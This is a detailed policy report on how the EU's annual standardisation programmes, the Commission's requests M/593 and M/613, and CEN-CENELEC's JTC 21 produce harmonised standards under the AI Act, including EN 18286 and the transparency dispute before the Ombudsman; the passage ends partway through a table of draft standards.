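# The EU's annual standardisation programmes and the standards for the AI Act

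## How a European standard gains legal effect under the AI Act

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so that companies can apply an EU law. EU product law has relied on such standards since 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and follows the same pattern for high-risk AI systems. These systems carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, either because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, or because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I).

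Every year the Commission publishes a programme of the European standards it intends to request, and since 2022 these programmes have included standards for AI. Before a company can rely on a planned standard, the Commission must formally request it, and the standard must be drafted, voted on, reviewed and cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Checking the status of the AI standards therefore means consulting the programmes for what the Commission planned, the requests for what it ordered, and the records of publication and citation for which standards have been published and have legal effect.

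### From the programme to the request

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs the process. Article 8 requires the Commission to adopt an annual Union work programme for European standardisation, listing the standards it "intends to request". The Commission first consults the standards organisations, the member states and the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. The programme does not commit the Commission to sending those requests or oblige anyone to write or deliver a standard. In urgent cases, the Commission may also send a request that no programme announced.

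A standardisation request under Article 10 is a Commission decision that asks the standards organisations to write named standards by a set date. The Commission decides what those standards must contain, but a committee of member-state representatives first votes on the draft decision, and a qualified majority against it can block adoption. Once the organisations receive the request, they have one month to accept or refuse it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests the AI standards, ceases to apply if its addressees refuse it.

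Those addressees are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrotechnical matters. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Since an amendment of December 2022, only representatives of the national bodies may accept or refuse a request, take on the work items needed to fulfil it, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. Company experts can write much of a standard but have no vote of their own in these decisions.

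Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, they have a task, a deadline and a duty to report on progress. The Commission has few ways to force them to deliver. The 2012 regulation sets no fine for a late standard, but as a rule the EU pays its lump-sum grants for drafting only if the organisations adopt the standard within the period set in the request. The national standards bodies have firmer obligations. They may not do anything that would prejudice a harmonised standard while it is being prepared, and they must withdraw conflicting national standards once it is published.

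### Drafting, comment and vote

CEN and CENELEC gave the AI work to JTC 21, a joint technical committee they set up in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's overview of the committee, *Artificial Intelligence*. Experts join through their national bodies, and participants come from organisations in more than 20 countries, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's presentation to member-state officials, which the Council of the EU circulated.

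Under Article 2 of the 2012 regulation, a European standard is a "harmonised standard" only if a European organisation adopts it on the basis of a request from the Commission. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, among JTC 21's published standards. EN 18274 is not a harmonised standard, because none of the ten items in the Commission's request covers it.

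The European Commission follows the drafting but has no vote. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, sent it an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that seven of its officials were registered in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft. If the procedure is sound and the content meets the legal requirements, the Commission has no power to interfere with the technical substance.

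When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. The national bodies make it available, collect comments from anyone interested and send in their positions. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, ordinarily follows. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to skip that ballot for the AI standards whenever the enquiry comes out positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the step exceptional and temporary. If the organisations skip the vote, they deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so they can publish a standard with a flaw that a commenter correctly identified.

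CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. Companies can buy and follow it from that day, and some will have good commercial reasons to, but it still has no legal effect under the AI Act.

### Assessment and citation

A European standard gains legal effect only after two steps. First, the Commission and the standards organisations check whether the text meets the standardisation request. Then, if the standard also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal "without delay", which is known as citation. Because this duty applies only once the Commission's own assessment favours the standard, the Commission has the final say in practice.

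The European Commission checks standards for the AI Act in-house, using staff of its AI Office with help from its Joint Research Centre. The Commission says they use a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, for example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. About a dozen officials did a trial check of all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

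A standard already in wide use can fail the assessment. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the AI Act's rule on quality management because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from those of the Act. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament may object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover, even after the standard has been cited in the Official Journal. If the standard has not yet been cited, the Commission decides whether to cite it, cite it with restrictions or leave it uncited, and the member states' committee only advises. If it has already been cited, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, and the committee can block the decision.

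Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, disagrees with the Commission about how much public law should govern standardisation. The group relies on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. If they are law, the group argues, the public should know who the drafting experts work for and be able to read the minutes. The Commission replies that a standard becomes part of EU law only on citation, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has the stronger argument on timing, since an uncited standard changes nobody's legal position. But the complaint is mostly about influence over the drafting, which is over by the time of citation, and the Commission reviews the finished text but does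 not rewrite it.

### What the presumption of conformity covers

Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives citation its legal effect. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a cited harmonised standard, or to cited parts of one, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, an online copy of the law as amended in 2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that, in practice, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity if they doubt the system.

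The requirements in question are those for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, has to meet them:

- **Article 9:** the provider runs a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system.
- **Article 10:** it trains, validates and tests the system on data that meet quality criteria, and checks those data for bias.
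- **Article 11:** it draws up technical documentation before the system goes on the market.
- **Article 12:** it builds the system to log events automatically.
- **Article 13:** it makes the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it (the Act calls them deployers) to interpret the output, and supplies instructions.
- **Article 14:** it designs the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use.
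- **Article 15:** it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires the provider to keep a quality management system with written policies and procedures for complying with the Act.

The words "to the extent" in Article 40(1) limit the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a cited standard covers. A provider that follows a cited standard on logging is presumed to meet the logging requirements but still has to prove that it meets the others. Each cited standard has an annex that shows which articles of the law its clauses cover. Article 40(1) also applies to general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and many other products, but the Commission had not requested any standards for these by October 2026.

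Compliance with a standard "is not compulsory" under the definition in Article 2 of the 2012 regulation, and citation does not change that. The AI Act's requirements are compulsory, but a provider may meet them by another method if it can show that the method works. BSI, the British standards body, describes harmonised standards as "one possible way" to approach compliance. Other ways are likely to be harder, because the provider has to build the argument itself and cannot rely on a presumption of conformity if an authority disagrees. Standards can also affect which conformity assessment procedures are open to a manufacturer. Some EU product laws let manufacturers choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI that amended the Act, confirms that they keep this choice when the product contains a high-risk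 AI system.

### Human oversight, from Article 14 to a draft standard

The human oversight requirement shows how these steps fit together, though it has not completed all of them. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 contains no test for any of this. It does not specify, for example, how fast a stop function has to work or how to check that operators really do question the output. A standard is supposed to fill that gap.

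The Commission announced in Action 15, a numbered entry in its 2024 annual programme, that it would revise an earlier request for AI standards. The revised request followed in June 2025, and its fifth item is human oversight of AI systems. Within JTC 21, Working Group 4, which covers foundational and societal aspects, is responsible for this item. Its draft is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a standard that is not yet final. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft provides terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market.

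DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, counts one finished harmonised standard and describes the rest as under development. A provider preparing for Article 14, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, can therefore plan around the draft, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

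EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard that has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The standard had no legal effect for the next two and a half months, until Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which the citation applied. The European Parliament briefing dates the standard's publication to October, apparently confusing it with the citation.

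Even for EN 18286, the first cited standard, the presumption of conformity is uncertain. The standard covers Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. For those systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). The 2026 amendment added a paragraph to Article 40(2) on future standards for AI in regulated products, which refers to a presumption for both sections, but legislators left this part of Article 40(1) unchanged. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives no presumption for Article 17. The Commission plainly expects the standard to count, since it ordered the standard for Article 17 and then cited it, but a provider whose quality management system is challenged may still have to argue that the presumption applies.

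## What the annual programmes say about AI, 2022 to 2026

The process that led to EN 18286 began in February 2022, when the Commission included AI in its annual programme of planned standards. AI appears again in the programmes for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Commission left AI off its lists of policy priorities in 2024 and 2025, but put it first in 2026.

### Actions and policy priorities

Each action in a programme's annex lists the planned standards, the law or policy they support and their purpose. The Commission singles out a few actions as policy priorities. It says these deserve "particular attention" from the standards organisations, which includes working on them faster.

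Most actions are not priorities. In *The 2024 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2024), the European Commission lists 72 actions and eight priorities, which cover nine of the actions. The Commission's notice *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2025) lists 78 actions and six priorities, each covering one action. Cybersecurity, hydrogen technologies and electric vehicle charging were priorities in 2024 but remained in the 2025 programme only as ordinary actions.

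| Programme | Size | AI entry | Law cited | Subjects listed | Was AI a policy priority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 planned requests | Point 63 | Not confirmed | Safe and trustworthy AI | In a table of "urgencies" |
| 2023 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| 2024 | 72 actions | Action 15, "Revision of standardisation request in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence" | The 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Thirteen, from risk management to energy-efficient development of general-purpose models | No (eight priorities) |
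| 2025 | 78 actions | Action 11, "Artificial intelligence" | The AI Act | Requirements for high-risk systems, obligations of general-purpose model providers, resource and energy efficiency | No (six priorities) |
| 2026 | 43 actions | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes, first of five |

### Was AI an "urgency" in 2022?

In 2022 the European Commission called the standards it wanted first "urgencies", but its documents are inconsistent about whether AI was one of them. That December it circulated the *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), the draft of its first request for AI standards. The draft cites point 63 of the 2022 programme's annex as the basis for the request and gives the table's title as "Standardisation urgencies set by the Commission on the Standardisation strategy".

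The covering text of the European Commission's *The 2022 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2022) lists eight urgencies, including Covid-19 vaccines, hydrogen and the certification of chips, but not AI. The European Commission (2022) adopted the programme together with a standardisation strategy, and its press release on the strategy also left AI out of the six urgent areas. In the strategy, the Commission promised to act "imminently" on the urgencies by sending requests and providing money.

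These documents may not contradict each other. The covering text says only that the urgencies "include" the eight entries. The first entry, a review of existing standards to meet goals including those of Europe's Digital Decade, the EU's digital policy programme, is broad enough to cover AI. The table may also have listed much more than the areas the Commission discussed publicly. Eurovent's *2022 annual programme for standardisation published* (2022), a notice from a trade association for ventilation and cooling companies, counts 69 planned requests that year, up from 22 in 2021. So AI was probably an urgency formally, but the Commission did not present it as one.

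It is unconfirmed whether the 2023 programme had an entry on AI or listed AI as a priority. The European Commission carried over four subjects from the 2023 priorities into 2024: quantum technologies, critical raw materials, cybersecurity and hydrogen. AI is not one of them, but it could still have been a 2023 priority that the Commission dropped after one year.

### How the wording changed

The 2024 entry starts from work that already existed. Its first ten subjects match the ten items in the December 2022 draft request, in the same order, from risk management to conformity assessment. The European Commission then added three more:

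- biometric identification
- the "resource performance" of AI systems, meaning how much energy and other resources they use
- energy-efficient development of general-purpose AI models

The third addition reflects the negotiated text of the AI Act, although the entry cites the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added those rules during negotiations and reached a political agreement in December 2023, two months before the programme came out. Article 40(2) of the final Act requires the Commission to request standardisation work on both energy subjects.

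By March 2025 the Act was in force, and the European Commission rewrote the entry to match it. The ten subjects became "essential requirements for high-risk artificial intelligence systems", and the entry no longer mentions biometric identification by name. The 2024 entry provided for "technical specifications", while the 2025 entry provides for harmonised standards, which can give a presumption of conformity, and other standardisation documents. The stated purpose in 2024 included strengthening European competitiveness, but the 2025 version closely follows Article 1 of the Act, including its references to democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection.

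The largest change in 2025 is the addition of "obligations for providers of general-purpose artificial intelligence models". In 2024 the Commission had planned standards only on the energy used in developing these models. The obligations are much broader. For example, providers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards covering all these obligations, although the 2025 programme suggests that it would.

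### How the Commission draws up a programme

Proposals come from Commission departments and the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, according to *Annual Union Work Programme on Standardisation 2024* (Batta, 2024), presented in a webinar for the Commission. The Commission set up the Forum in January 2023 to advise it on standards policy. Its 55 members come from national governments, standards organisations, industry, civil society and universities, according to CEN and CENELEC's *High-Level Forum on Standardization*. A sub-group of their deputies, known as sherpas, helps identify the annual priorities.

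The 2024 programme took most of a year to prepare. In May 2023 DIGITAL SME, a Forum member that represents small digital companies, was invited to propose up to five actions, according to its *2024 annual Union work programme for European standardisation*. The European Commission's *Preliminary draft of the 2024 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2023) followed on 13 October. Four days later, while a wider stakeholder consultation was still running, the Commission opened a survey asking Forum members to choose the three most important actions in the draft. It published the final programme in February 2024.

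In its completed form for the European Commission's *Top 3 Priorities Survey for the 2024 Annual European Union Work Programme* (2023), one member, the Dutch economy ministry, chose the transport and storage of hydrogen, critical raw materials and quantum technologies. The Commission made raw materials and quantum technologies priorities. It also made the action on hydrogen technologies a priority, but not the separate action on hydrogen transport and storage.

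The High-Level Forum advises the Commission on the annual programmes. In both the 2024 and the 2025 programme, the Commission wrote that it had taken the Forum's advice into account, but it did not publish the advice there or explain where it departed from it. The Forum's *2027 AUWP* (2026), a survey of members on the 2027 programme, states that the final decision remains with the Commission and requires every proposal to have a specific link to an EU policy or law. AI easily meets this condition, so it cannot explain why AI was not on the priority list in earlier years.

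The Forum is now in its second mandate. CEN and CENELEC's *The High-Level Forum on Standardization held its fourth meeting* (2026) lists the annual programme among seven areas of work for 2026. The aim is to connect the programme better to long-term planning.

### Why AI lacked the label in 2024 and 2025

The Commission gave no reason for leaving AI off the list. It may have thought AI was less urgent than hydrogen or batteries, or it may have seen no need to promote work it had already ordered.

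There is little evidence that AI was less urgent. In its December 2022 draft request, the European Commission set 31 January 2025 as the deadline for all ten AI items, a short time for a new field of standards. When the 2024 programme came out, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, described its strategic areas as ranging "from raw materials to quantum", and the passage that Batta quotes does not mention AI. But the label never covered everything the Commission wanted quickly.

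The case for "already ordered" is stronger, at least for 2024. Action 15 is titled as a revision of an existing request, and the Commission had written in the 2022 draft that it might amend the request once the AI Act was adopted, to ask for harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC did not need a priority label to start work they had already been asked to do.

The explanation that an existing request keeps a subject off the priority list fits 2025 less well, because Action 11 included the obligations of general-purpose model providers, and the Commission had not requested standards for those. It fits 2026 even worse. AI became a priority in that year's programme, although the Commission had already sent its revised AI request in June 2025.

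The survey's design may also have affected the result. Members could each choose only three subjects and were asked where the Commission should be "actively involved", so they had a reason to choose subjects that still needed its support. AI could therefore receive few votes even if every member thought it important. The Dutch form is consistent with this, but it is one reply from a forum of more than fifty members.

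The documents support describing the AI work in 2024 as "already ordered", but they do not show that the Commission left out the label for this reason. The missing label is weak evidence of how much the Commission cared about AI standards, and it is not evidence that work on them had stopped.

### AI at the top of the list in 2026

CEN and CENELEC (2026) report that the 2026 programme has 43 actions and five priorities, the first of which is "Artificial Intelligence and the transition to a data economy". The others are quantum technologies, construction, security and resilience, and the green transition together with the ecodesign of products.

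Some of AI's apparent rise may come from a change in what the Commission calls a priority. In 2024 and 2025 a priority was one or two numbered actions, such as the recycling of permanent magnets. The green transition is far broader and was the heading for 39 separate actions in 2025. The opening of the official notice also suggests this change. In the Spanish version, the European Commission's *Programa de trabajo de la Unión de 2026 sobre normalización europea* (2026) mentions strategic priorities before the standards the Commission plans to request. The corresponding sentences in 2024 and 2025 mention only the standards.

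AI also shares the heading with the data economy. In 2024 and 2025 the Commission already had a priority on data, the EU Trusted Data Framework, which supports rules on data sharing. The new heading could therefore mean that the Commission is giving AI more attention, or only that it has added AI to an old priority. For a company that builds AI systems, the actions under the heading matter more than the heading itself, which does not show whether the plan still includes general-purpose models.

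### The proposal to replace the 2012 regulation

Regulation 1025/2012, which requires these programmes, may soon change. The Commission planned to present a revision at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, an article by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The revision is part of the European Product Act, a package that also covers market surveillance and the general rules on conformity assessment and CE marking. In *European Product Act*, CEN and CENELEC support revising all these rules in parallel so that they fit together.

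According to the law firm MAAK, the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation on 6 October 2026, COM(2026) 780, which would repeal the 2012 regulation. The proposal came only a few days later than planned.

Repealing the European Union's 2012 regulation would remove Article 8, which contains the duty to publish an annual programme. The new regulation could contain a similar duty, but MAAK does not mention the annual programme in its summary of the proposal, so the effect on future programmes is unconfirmed. Article 8 still applies until Parliament and the Council adopt a new law. Preparations for the 2027 programme began before the proposal, and Forum members had until 4 June 2026 to suggest areas for it.

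## What the Commission formally requested, and how it differs from the programmes

The Commission has sent CEN and CENELEC two formal requests for AI standards, one in May 2023 and a revised one in June 2025. They cover the same ten subjects, which correspond to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Neither covers general-purpose AI models or energy use, although the Commission had announced standards on both in its annual programmes.

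### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission adopted the first request, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, known as M/593, on 22 May 2023. The M stands for "mandate", an older word for a standardisation request. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the Commission asked for European standards in support of "Union policy on artificial intelligence". CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, but in September 2024 they reported significant delays. By then the Act was in force, and on 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with M/613.

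| | M/593 | M/613 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | C(2023)3215 | C(2025)3871 |
| Purpose | To support Union policy on AI | To support the AI Act |
| Main product | European standards | Harmonised standards |
| Subjects | Ten | The same ten |
| Deadline | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every three months |
| Expiry | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

For companies, the change to harmonised standards matters most, because only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. Both requests also allow other "standardisation deliverables", such as technical specifications, which cannot give it.

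The ten subjects in M/613, with the articles of the AI Act they support, are:

1. risk management systems (Article 9)
2. governance and quality of datasets (Article 10)
3. record keeping through logging (Article 12)
4. transparency and information for users (Article 13)
5. human oversight (Article 14)
6. accuracy (Article 15)
7. robustness (Article 15)
8. cybersecurity (Article 15)
9. quality management systems, including monitoring after a product is on the market (Article 17)
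10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements (Article 43)

The Commission wants at least one harmonised standard for each of the first nine items. For conformity assessment, it accepts either a harmonised standard or another deliverable. Technical documentation (Article 11) has no item of its own, but CEN and CENELEC must cover it fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

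M/613 expires at the end of February 2027. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace M/613 for any standard that is unfinished by then.

### From announcement to adoption

Each request cites a programme in its recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU decision. The draft of M/593 cites point 63 of the 2022 programme, and M/613 cites Action 15 of the 2024 programme.

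The Commission dates that programme to 15 February 2024. On 14 January 2025, it notified stakeholders of its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) and gave them until 11 February to comment. It adopted the final text five months after the notification. The revision took 16 months from announcement to adoption, about as long as the first request, which took 15.

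Some of the delay in the first eleven months was unavoidable, since the Act entered into force only in August 2024. The five months after the notification affected the timetable more, because the European Commission kept the draft's new deadline of 31 August 2025 in the final text. In January that deadline would have given CEN and CENELEC seven and a half months, but by June it left them ten weeks. They had two months to submit an updated work programme, so it could arrive about a week before the standards were due. The first three-monthly report would be due only after the deadline. The timetable made little sense as a plan for finishing the work, although drafting had continued under M/593 in the meantime.

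The draft would only have amended M/593, but the changes were so extensive that the Commission decided to repeal and replace that request. The refusal clause in the final text appears to contain a mistake. If CEN and CENELEC had refused M/613, the clause would have kept in force "C(2019) 4281 in its version of 22 May 2023", but that date belongs to C(2023)3215. A refusal could therefore have left it unclear which request applied.

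### Conditions on content and reporting

In an annex to M/613, the European Commission requires the standards to include technical specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance and, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The Commission also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats statistical accuracy as only one way to measure it. For example, a hiring tool might reproduce a company's past decisions almost perfectly and still be poor at finding suitable candidates.

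The standards have to work for very different products, from hiring tools to medical devices. The Commission accepts that they cannot address every intended purpose, but asks that they cover at least "a range of technical solutions and options" for manufacturers to choose from. Offering options is hard to reconcile with the rule against arbitrary choices in the Commission's assessment checklist. A single accuracy threshold would be unsuitable for most products, but if each provider sets its own, the standard specifies little. In M/613, the Commission partly addresses this by asking for guidance on how to choose and, where justified, for metrics specific to certain kinds of system.

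If a standard covers a legal requirement only partly, its annex must also identify what is missing. A clause that merely refers to another standard cannot be presented as covering the requirements that standard addresses. CEN and CENELEC may build on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions.

The request also requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and to take account of work by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which is not an addressee. Their progress reports must describe how they enabled small firms and "societal stakeholders" to participate. These reports go to the Commission, and M/613 does not require anyone to publish them. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that the reports were due every six months, which was the interval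 under M/593.

### Which planned subjects are missing

| Subject | 2024 programme | 2025 programme | M/613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten subjects for high-risk systems | Each named | Under one heading | Requested |
| Biometric identification | Named | Not named | Optional |
| Resource and energy efficiency of AI systems | Named | Named | Not requested |
| Energy-efficient development of general-purpose models | Named | Not named separately | Not requested |
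| Obligations of general-purpose model providers | Not named | Named | Not requested |

The Commission kept the scope of the 2023 request and left out the three subjects it had added in 2024. One of these, biometric identification, is still partly present, because the Commission allows but does not require the standards to deal with the biometric uses in point 1 of the Act's Annex III.

The Commission adopted M/613 after the 2025 programme came out, but its recitals mention only the 2024 programme. M/613 therefore completes the revision announced in 2024 and does not carry out the plans added in 2025, the most important of which concerns general-purpose models.

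### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Under Article 40(2) of the AI Act, the Commission must issue standardisation requests "without undue delay". These must cover all the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", the obligations of general-purpose model providers. The words "as applicable" give the Commission some room to decide whether and when to request standards for these models. In the 2025 programme, the Commission said it intended to request them, but it had not done so by October 2026. At the pace of its two earlier requests, it would have issued one based on that programme in the summer of 2026.

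The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the code and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the technical standards. The Act likewise allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

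A provider can use the Code as evidence of compliance, but unlike a cited standard, it does not give a presumption of conformity. However, a code is quicker to write and easier to revise, which is useful for models that change every few months. There is a reasonable case for starting with a code, but without a Commission request, CEN and CENELEC cannot produce the harmonised standard that is supposed to follow it.

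A dispute about documenting energy consumption shows one weakness of relying on the Code. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to exempt them in certain circumstances, and asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. With a harmonised standard, the Commission could have restricted its citation to the parts that meet the law.

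The Ombudsman closed that inquiry in October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to pursue the AI Act's energy objectives (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### Energy and resource use

The Commission has less discretion over energy than over general-purpose models. Article 40(2) requires the Commission also to request deliverables on reporting and documentation that improve the resource performance of AI systems, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The words "as applicable" do not qualify this duty. M/613 nevertheless covers neither subject, and mentions environmental protection only as a general aim of the Act.

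*Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that the Commission "issues standardisation requests" on these subjects. This describes the Commission's duty under the Act and is not evidence that it has made such a request. The Commission could still comply by sending a separate request, but the longer it waits, the harder it is to argue that there has been no undue delay.

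The Commission may be waiting for a way to measure energy use. The Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission procured a study to support a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives and possibly an energy label. The study covers the development of AI and its everyday use. Agreeing on a method first would make a standard easier to write, but the Act does not require a method before the Commission makes the request.

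### Standards for products under two laws

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended Article 40(2) so that the Commission must also request deliverables that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together. For instance, a manufacturer of an AI-based medical device has to manage risks under both the AI Act and the medical device rules. If each law has its own standards, the manufacturer may have to do similar work twice or reconcile different instructions.

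In M/613, the European Commission already deals with part of this problem by requiring the AI standards to be consistent with standards for regulated products and to complement them. But even if the two sets of standards are consistent, a company could still lack a single procedure for meeting both. The Commission adopted M/613 more than a year before the amendment, and it is unconfirmed whether it has since sent a request under the new duty.

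### The dispute over who writes the standards

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the drafting of AI standards. The campaign group wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations and the meeting minutes, publish working documents, make consultants name the clients they represent and do more to balance the interests involved.

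In September, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical choices.

Much of the argument is about whether large technology companies dominate the drafting committee, JTC 21. The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission's reply gives no response rate and the results are on a platform closed to the public. An expert who counts as independent may also be a consultant with industry clients, which is why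 the group that complained wants consultants to name their clients. The Commission cannot check this itself, because the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The group's claim of dominance is equally hard to verify.

There is better evidence that other interests have a role in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes, though, and has little to work on because the Commission made no request on energy. The EU gives the four organisations an average of about €4.2 million a year for their standards work on all subjects, including AI.

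The Commission rejected the expert-group rules mainly because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that develop AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full. But the group's specific demands were mostly for disclosure, and an expert who works for a company can disclose that and still take part. The Commission's only reply on that point was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

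CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in a short statement that the Commission attached to its reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating on the work, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, with about 500 subscribers, as going beyond what is customary for other standards. The public can learn about the work from these, but not who is doing it. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

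The European Ombudsman was not yet satisfied on transparency in April 2026. She noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

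The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

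The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gives these suggestions more prominence than it gives the finding in the Commission's favour. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it could act on them by making the publication of affiliations or minutes a condition of its next standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC would be free to refuse that request.

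## What has been delivered, why it is late, and when the presumption can apply

The European Parliament notes that CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines, 30 April and 31 August 2025. EN 18286 is still the only requested standard they have finished. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so they could still finish the others in time.

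### The status of each standard

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité. Most of the published documents do not address the Commission's request. EN 18286 does, and it is the only one the Commission has cited.

Most of the stages below are as of December 2025, when the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported on the drafts. Several drafts have probably advanced since then. ETUC provides the secretariat for the newsletter, which a JTC 21 task group reviews.

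| Standard | Subject | Latest confirmed stage or plan |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft under revision, December 2025 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry planned for January 2026 |
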